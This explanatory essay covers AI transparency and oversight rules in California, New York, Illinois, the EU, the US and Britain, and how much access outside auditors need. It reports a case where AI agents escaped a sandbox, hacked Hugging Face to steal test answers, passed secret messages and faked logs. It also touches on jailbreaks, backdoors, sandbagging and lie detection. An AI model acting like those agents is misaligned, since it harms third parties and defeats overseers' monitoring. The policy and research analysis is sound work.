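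Hattingh also feared that generous redaction clauses would encourage companies to expect the same protection from future laws. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy. A company whose secrets the law has always protected might likewise argue that it had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the protection would continue.

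The same ruling allowed the agency to publish data that Monsanto submitted after the promise had lapsed, so a state that tightened its rules could probably apply them to later assessments. But in 2002 a federal appeals court relied on a long tradition of secrecy to protect tobacco companies' ingredient lists, even without an explicit promise. New York seems best placed to defend such a change, because its act lets regulators consider new publication duties, which makes it harder for a company to claim it expected the present ones to last.

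### The Illinois audits

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required this. California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

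The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read this material on company premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

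The audit covers compliance with the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. An auditor could find that a redaction was unnecessary, but Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the expertise or the interest to decide disputed trade-secret claims. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a separate part of the act.

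The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what the auditor reviewed and how. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the company may still apply the permitted redactions if they request access to the report. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from records requests, so the legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. But only the company and its auditor are sure to see the whole report.

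### Public-records requests

Americans can often use a public-records request to obtain documents that a company has filed with a state, but all three acts restrict this. California exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from its Public Records Act. Its legislature reasoned that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same kinds of documents, as well as auditors' notes and working papers.

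New York's exemption may have a gap. The New York State Senate's text, as printed in January 2026, exempts assessments of internal use filed under section 1421 of the state's business law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The mismatch looks like a leftover from copying California's act, where the equivalent duty is in the earlier section. A court might well treat it as a slip, and other exemptions could apply, but someone requesting the assessments could argue that this one does not.

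The public will instead get yearly state reports with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents the states have reviewed. The states must leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Only a few companies qualify as large developers, so even an anonymised description could reveal which one was involved, and officials may therefore keep the reports vague.

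### Why OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with the usual filters switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

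The three acts use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require harm that has already happened. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The attack on Hugging Face caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it could qualify only under the fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

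KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to make models deceive their developer or attack a real company. Their reading fits the act's wording better, because the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

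In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, partly answered this question. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is hard to describe as anything but an attempt to deceive monitors, so the case for a duty to report looks stronger now than when the state official testified.

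The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises the risk a little, and this attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of agents escaped a sealed environment and concealed it, which is arguably the kind of evidence that should change an estimate of that risk. Both positions seem reasonable, and the company has to decide within 15 days whether to report, often before anyone outside has enough information to disagree.

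Arnold and Llerena think the definition gets the order backwards, because governments need reports to find out whether an incident points to a larger danger. They would make companies report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards. In response to criticism, the Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving out this particular attack.

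If OpenAI had been required to report the incident, the public might have learned less than it did. The report would have gone to the state and been exempt from public records requests. SB 53 requires such a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary account and the investigation the company allowed both contained more than that. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the act, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August.

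### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little. A company can adopt any safety plan it likes, he said, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

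Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, it could face a penalty under SB 53 if it broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. This gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

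### Companion chatbots in California

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, addresses more personal harms from companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, since many people use it for company.

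The operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish details of that protocol on its website.

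From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office must post the data online, and the act has no redaction clause like the one in SB 53. But the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It leaves out the times when a chatbot should have referred a user and didn't. Without the number of users or of conversations about suicide, a high figure could mean that a company is careful or that its users are in unusual distress. OpenAI's test scores on self-harm are more informative for a parent, but SB 243 doesn't require companies to publish such scores.

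SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, a right that the frontier laws do not give individuals.

### What Congress might change

Federal law could add to these duties or replace them. Proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from July 2026, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. How much the public would learn from these audits depends on who receives the results. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, so the public could lose access to documents it is now entitled to read. The company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

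SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three acts also let a company follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if the state has designated that standard as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits. California does not require the federal standard to include reports to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports from companies that switch. New York requires companies that switch to send it copies of their reports.

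## What do regulators and government testers see that the public does not?

California's emergency office receives summaries that the public can't read. The European Union's regulator can expect much more, including a company's full argument for releasing a powerful model and samples of the test transcripts. Government testers in the United States and Britain can test a model themselves before its release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Little of this reaches the public, and the rules of the American scheme are also secret.

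### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act gives little detail about what a company must write down, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the Code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must find their own way to show compliance.

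The Code's safety chapter requires two main documents. A company must give its safety framework, without redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. It must also submit a model report explaining why it thinks a particular model is safe enough to release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can take 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

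A model report contains much more of the evidence than a system card usually does. The company must explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it tried to get the model's best performance, and under what conditions its case for release would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Five is very few, but the samples must be chosen at random, so the company cannot pick flattering ones. The three 2025 cards that Reed and colleagues scored had no samples and did not state when the case for release would stop holding. In the invented biology test, an official could read five of the 1,000 transcripts and see whether the model scored zero because it refused to answer or because it was unable to.

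METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, shows how a company might carry out these duties. Its imaginary developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A company can add other risks, but emotional dependence isn't one of the four, so the AI Office may know little more than the public does about Luna's poor score.

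The AI Office is more likely to learn about harm to individual users from incident reports. Under the Code, a company has 10 days to report that its model has contributed, even indirectly, to a person's death, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports could cover a user's suicide, which California's SB 53 would not normally cover.

### What European customers and the public receive

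| Recipient | What the developer provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Safety framework, model report and incident reports, plus technical documentation on request | Redactions only where national security law requires them |
| Business customers | Documentation of what the model can do, its limitations and how to build on it | The developer may protect its trade secrets |
| The public | A summary of the training data, and sometimes summaries of the framework and model report | The developer may leave out sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken its safeguards |

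Business customers that build on a model are entitled to enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The Act's list of required contents includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the formats it accepts and the kinds of data used in training, but not safety test results. Signatories of the Code also promise to answer a customer's further questions, normally within 14 days. A clinic that builds an advice service on a chatbot model could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without its self-harm test scores, but it has no right to the model report.

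The public has a firm right only to the summary of training data, which Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grades. Under the Code, companies also publish summaries of the safety framework and the model report, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company makes that judgement first. Companies that already publish system cards may have to add very little.

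Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply it to respect the confidentiality of the trade secrets, source code and other business information they receive. EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under a 2001 law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. A request for a model report would be a good test of that exception, because the report covers risks to the public but also contains details that rivals would like to have.

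### Who signed the Code, and how the EU enforces the Act

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

Although Mistral signed, the Future of Life Institute marked the company down in 2026 for having no published safety framework. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral gave the AI Office an unpublished framework or concluded that its models don't yet require one.

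The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have fined any company in the first four months of enforcement. The Commission does not have to announce a request for documents, so it could have used its milder powers without the public knowing.

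The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not those for general-purpose models.

### The American framework for testing before release

No federal law requires a similar report in the United States, so the government relies on companies' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models. The department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

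On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that created a broader scheme. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days run only to that limited release. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules apply to the government's access.

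The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers expected to see the framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework but would not reveal its contents. An official told Axios that just because the contents were unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went through the document at a meeting, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

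Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models. The government must store these models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them.

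Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, added that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during such a pre-release period. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they were working partly from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

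Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for reviews they know little about. At the same meeting, officials said they planned a public event to promote the framework.

### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the government cleared the model for broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because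 other companies saw what happened to Anthropic.

The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more that an administration could favour its friends unnoticed, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. It has not shown that anything like this has happened.

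The case for publishing the testing scheme's rules is stronger the more the scheme works like licensing. Parties to a private testing agreement can reasonably keep its terms confidential. But if the government can keep a product off the market, competitors and customers have an interest in knowing the standard, and a company whose product is blocked needs to know it to challenge the decision.

### The requests for publication and the refusal

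In August a group of US senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of how it decides to restrict models, with a classified annex if necessary. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for a reply within 30 days and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by encouraging companies to build trusted American models.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the White House AI framework. They ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, the signatories ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some passages (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition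 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They warn that sharing the document only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argues in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the government has shown its rules to a few companies and left everyone else to hope that it uses its power well. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), subtitled "Very partly", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in mid-September that the government had responded with 132 pages of records.

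The government refused to release the framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter of 30 October and the attached index. The government found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

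According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House's main argument for secrecy is that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since publishing it could show attackers which abilities most worry the government and let companies train their models to do well on it. It is less clear why that reason would justify withholding all seven pages of a document about how companies deal with the government.

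The index cites three of the Act's exemptions as grounds for withholding the framework. Exemption 1 covers classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone has classified the document since or the official spoke imprecisely. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 5 mostly covers internal deliberations and legal advice, so Protect Democracy could argue that it doesn't apply to a document that officials reviewed with outside companies. The index does not cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, so the government is not relying on the companies' commercial secrets to withhold the framework.

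### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department's testing centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It used to publish some of its results. In November 2024, the centre and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. In 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

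In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that companies were worried in July about government secrecy and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

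In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the arrangement was informal. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

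Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could now be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both seem possible. The AP reported no case of anyone changing a finding, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. But the pause in publication makes the critics' fear hard to test, because nobody outside can compare what the testers found with what the government did next. By contrast, the AP noted, the federal agency that crash-tests cars shares its data with the public.

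### The Federal Trade Commission's questions about companion chatbots

The executive order is mostly about hacking, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has asked about harm to children and teenagers. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for such harm before and after release, design and approve chatbot characters, make money from users' engagement and enforce age limits. The companies must answer. The FTC can demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

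The companies' answers to the FTC could include evidence missing from OpenAI's cards, such as how a company measures emotional dependence in real use. So far the public appears to have only the announcement, the list of companies and a sample order. The law forbids the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so its reports on such studies usually combine the companies' answers.

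These FTC inquiries can also take years. In December 2020 the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies, and published its staff report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, long after the companies had replaced the models it described. The FTC can act sooner if it finds evidence that a company has broken the law, and a lawsuit would probably make some of the material public.

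### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the government's technology department. Its staff test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also test whether models could escape human control and how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. The institute also studies how AI affects ordinary users. In one of its surveys, about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year.

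The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. The government has published short memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that describe the cooperation in general terms, but the practical details of each test mostly remain private. The American framework's effect on the institute is also unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which only people who have read the framework can answer.

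The institute publishes research papers and free software for running evaluations. It has also released a few reports on named models, such as the joint one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers publish other findings in their system cards, often in a paragraph or two that they write themselves. The institute has said from the start that it is not a regulator and does not declare models safe, so a company can't fairly present an institute test as official approval.

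Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 models but leaves out most of their names. The institute found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for the first of two models released six months apart, and more than seven hours for the second. This is encouraging progress for the industry, but a business choosing between two chatbots can't learn from the report which one took ten minutes. Naming the weaker model could have sent attackers to it, although that is a much weaker reason for withholding the name once the company has fixed the fault or withdrawn the model.

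Britain's freedom of information law applies to the institute because it is part of a government department. But the law exempts information that a company supplied in confidence and has further exemptions for commercial interests and national security, so a request for a company's test results would probably fail.

### Does confidentiality make companies more honest?

The usual argument for confidential disclosure is that officials learn more from it than from public documents. Competitors, journalists and lawyers for injured users read public documents, so a company has reason to leave out its doubts. It can tell officials who are bound to secrecy that a filter fails one time in ten, or that its own staff disagree about the risk. Officials can then press the company to fix the fault before anyone exploits it.

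A US federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. A nuclear industry body had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety reports on condition that the agency not release them, and a watchdog group asked for copies. The court held that the government could withhold information supplied voluntarily if the supplier would not normally make it public. It reasoned partly that companies would otherwise stop supplying such information.

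The argument for confidentiality is strongest in Britain and the United States, where a company can largely choose what to show the testers. It is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them. But even there, a company that expects publication may write less down, leaving officials with less to demand.

Critics reply that the public then has to trust both the company and the official. If the AI Office reads a weak model report and does nothing, Europeans have no way to know. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that secrecy in the American scheme lets people suspect favouritism or a careless review when the government approves a model, and a grudge when it blocks one, as it did with Anthropic's. Secrecy also hurts officials who have done their work well, because they can't show it. Cato still thinks that details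 useful to a cyberattacker should stay classified.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different documents. The need for frankness is a good reason to protect what a company tells the government, such as transcripts, known weaknesses and internal disagreements, but a poor reason to withhold what the government itself writes, such as its review rules, the list of models it has tested or its conclusion about each one. A company would not become less candid if the public knew what counts as a covered model. The senators suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would separate the two kinds of material fairly well.

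Conclusions about named models are the hardest case, because an unfavorable one could make a company less willing to volunteer its next model. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a little evidence on this. It included the public finding that well-known jailbreaks usually beat the model's built-in safeguards, and Anthropic signed its memorandum with the British government three months later. But Anthropic advertises its commitment to safety, and other companies might react differently. The stakes were also lower then, because no government had yet forced a leading American model off the market.

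## How much access does an outside auditor need?

Black-box access lets an outside evaluator send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between. A December 2025 review by Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Whether that is enough depends on what an evaluator wants to know. A few hundred questions may show that a chatbot treats two groups of people differently, but even many thousands may not reveal hidden behaviour.

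### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that could define it. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

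At the first level, evaluators query the model before its release and read both its answers and its written reasoning. They can also try earlier versions from training, switch off the filters on requests and replies, and use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. In the invented biology test, the helpful-only version would help evaluators tell whether the model had refused to answer or lacked the knowledge. All this is still black-box access, but it includes much more than the public gets. The company also provides the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), an outline of the training data and a description of the safeguards. It can make statements about its own test results instead of sharing them. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal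 ones.

The second level lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. They could train it on papers about pathogens to see how much more dangerous a determined user might make it. They also see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, an evaluator who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it. Log-probabilities can reveal the same answer in a single attempt, at least if it is short. The company must also describe in detail how it ran its own evaluations.

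At the third level, evaluators can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They also receive the company's full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and the exact settings of the safety filters. The table gives examples of what an evaluator could learn at each level.

| Level | A question it can answer | A question it cannot reliably answer |
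|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box access, basic information | Can the model fix a failed laboratory procedure when nothing makes it refuse? | Does it have a dangerous ability that only a secret phrase unlocks? |
| 2. Grey-box access, more information | How much does it improve after further training on pathogen research? | Do the company's own transcripts support the score it published? |
| 3. White-box access, full information | Do those transcripts support the score? | Does the company have a more dangerous model that it hasn't shown the evaluators? |

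The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, which the Code treats as adequate for most evaluations, and the third allows more. Evaluators have often had much less. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and can't design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. But a longer period can delay a release, and if the company keeps changing the model during testing, the evaluators may be testing a version that nobody will use.

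The same researchers think leading companies could offer the second level now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

### What extra questions can replace

Companies are most reluctant to give access to a model's internals, so auditors would like to know whether other resources could substitute for that access. Goyal and colleagues studied this by varying three resources: access to the model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. The "auditor" in their experiments was a probe, a small neural network that they trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times to account for chance variation. Some combinations had many queries and no internal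 access, for example, while others had few queries and extensive internal access.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between how often a model outputs yes for one group and for another. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, each of which outputs yes or no based on five numbers, and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 of the classifier's answers, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 1 (one group always gets a yes and the other never does). Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes.

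Access made little difference here because the gap is defined by the model's answers, so an auditor who wants a better estimate mostly needs more of them. With 50 answers from each group, a simple estimate can easily be ten percentage points off, and halving that error takes four times as many answers. The same applies to estimating how often a chatbot gives a bad reply about self-harm, provided someone can grade the replies.

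The second task was to catch a company cheating by answering an auditor's query about one case with the model's response to a different case. The researchers built another 1,500 small classifiers and made the swaps hard to spot by choosing a similar case that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

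A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average. A classifier does its calculations in a series of layers, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held traces of the case the classifier had actually processed. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access would still make many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but more computing power rarely helped.

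The third task used four real language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The scores below use the same scale as those in the second task.

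| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No access to internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Access to the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the probe's lack of access to a layer. With all 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Once the probe had access to one layer, each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing a single layer. If it refused, the auditor could reasonably ask for far more transcripts instead.

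These trade-offs varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model where extra transcripts could fully replace internal access. A legal rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model claiming ignorance because the user had said they meant harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes did no better than chance for two of the models, and in those cases more access tended to make them worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail trained the probes to detect the kinds of lies in the training data rather than lying in general.

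### How far these results carry over to real audits

The exact figures probably don't carry over well to real audits. A classifier that reads five numbers is much simpler than a chatbot that accepts any text, and the researchers generated the classifiers' data artificially. They also knew which responses were false, whereas a real auditor doesn't and is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of a company's newest model lying. The models in the third task lied mainly because someone told them to, but an auditor would worry more about a model that deceives people without being told to. A better probe might also get more information from the same access.

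The general pattern seems more robust. Extra queries can often replace internal access when the question is what a model says, but often not when it is where an answer came from. This also helps explain an apparent disagreement with Charnock and colleagues, who write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". One of their examples is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If one request in a million contained the trigger, 10,000 random queries would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Extra queries work well for measuring a fairness gap, but poorly for finding something so rare.

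Researchers have tested the value of internal access more directly with auditing games, in which one group prepares a model with a known flaw and others try to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which the flaw was a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is good evidence that queries alone can miss a serious problem, but because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much each helped. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a different exercise, on detecting models that hide their abilities. Black-box methods missed some of these models and raised false alarms, while white-box methods did better but also had weaknesses.

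### How sure can an auditor be about a whole company?

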